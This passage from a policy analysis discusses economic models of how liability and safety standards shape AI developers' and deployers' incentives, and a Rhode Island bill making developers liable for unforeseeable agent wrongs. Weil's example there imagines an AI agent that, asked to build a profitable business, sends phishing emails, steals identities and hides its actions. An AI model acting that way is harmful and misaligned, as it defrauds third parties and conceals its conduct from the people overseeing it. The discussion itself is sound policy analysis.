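Economists disagree about how much less care the developer would take. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and the businesses that adapt its AI. They found that a weak safety standard for those businesses alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its own spending and relies on them to meet the standard. In one simulation with three businesses, two ended up with less safe products. Setting standards for both the developer and the businesses avoided the problem.

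Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find this backfiring effect in a model where competing businesses negotiate fees with the developer. The developer may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of making its AI safer. The outcome was similar when the developer was liable for accidents, as one would expect if the two sides can adjust the fee to reflect who pays. This suggests that who is liable matters less when companies bargain well, and more when deployers are numerous, poorly informed or unable to pay.

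The amount of liability matters too. Under a 2024 federal rule, American healthcare providers can be liable if their use of an algorithm discriminates against a protected group. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor using an AI tool that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients. As the doctor's liability rises, the doctor first uses the tool less for those patients. The developer improves the tool's accuracy for them only at higher levels of liability, and the doctor then uses it more. A modest penalty for deployers might similarly lead them to avoid certain customers without giving the developer enough reason to fix its AI agent.

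All three studies are theoretical, and Laufer and colleagues studied safety standards, not liability. But the studies support keeping the developer exposed to liability even when the deployer or user is the more obvious defendant. Joint and several liability is one way to do this, if a careless developer is among the parties held liable. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it and think the stronger incentives would justify slower deployment.

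A Rhode Island proposal, Senate Bill 358, would instead make a model's developer pay for an AI agent's conduct if it would be a civil wrong for a human to do the same, and if neither the user nor any business that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil, who helped design the bill, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done.

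This would give developers a good reason to share what they know. If the developer in the deposit case had sent its test results to the accounting firm, the firm could have foreseen the theft, and the developer would have had a defence to a claim under the bill. But a developer could seek the same protection by sending every customer a list of everything that might conceivably go wrong. For the bill to improve monitoring, courts would have to treat only specific, usable warnings as making the harm foreseeable.
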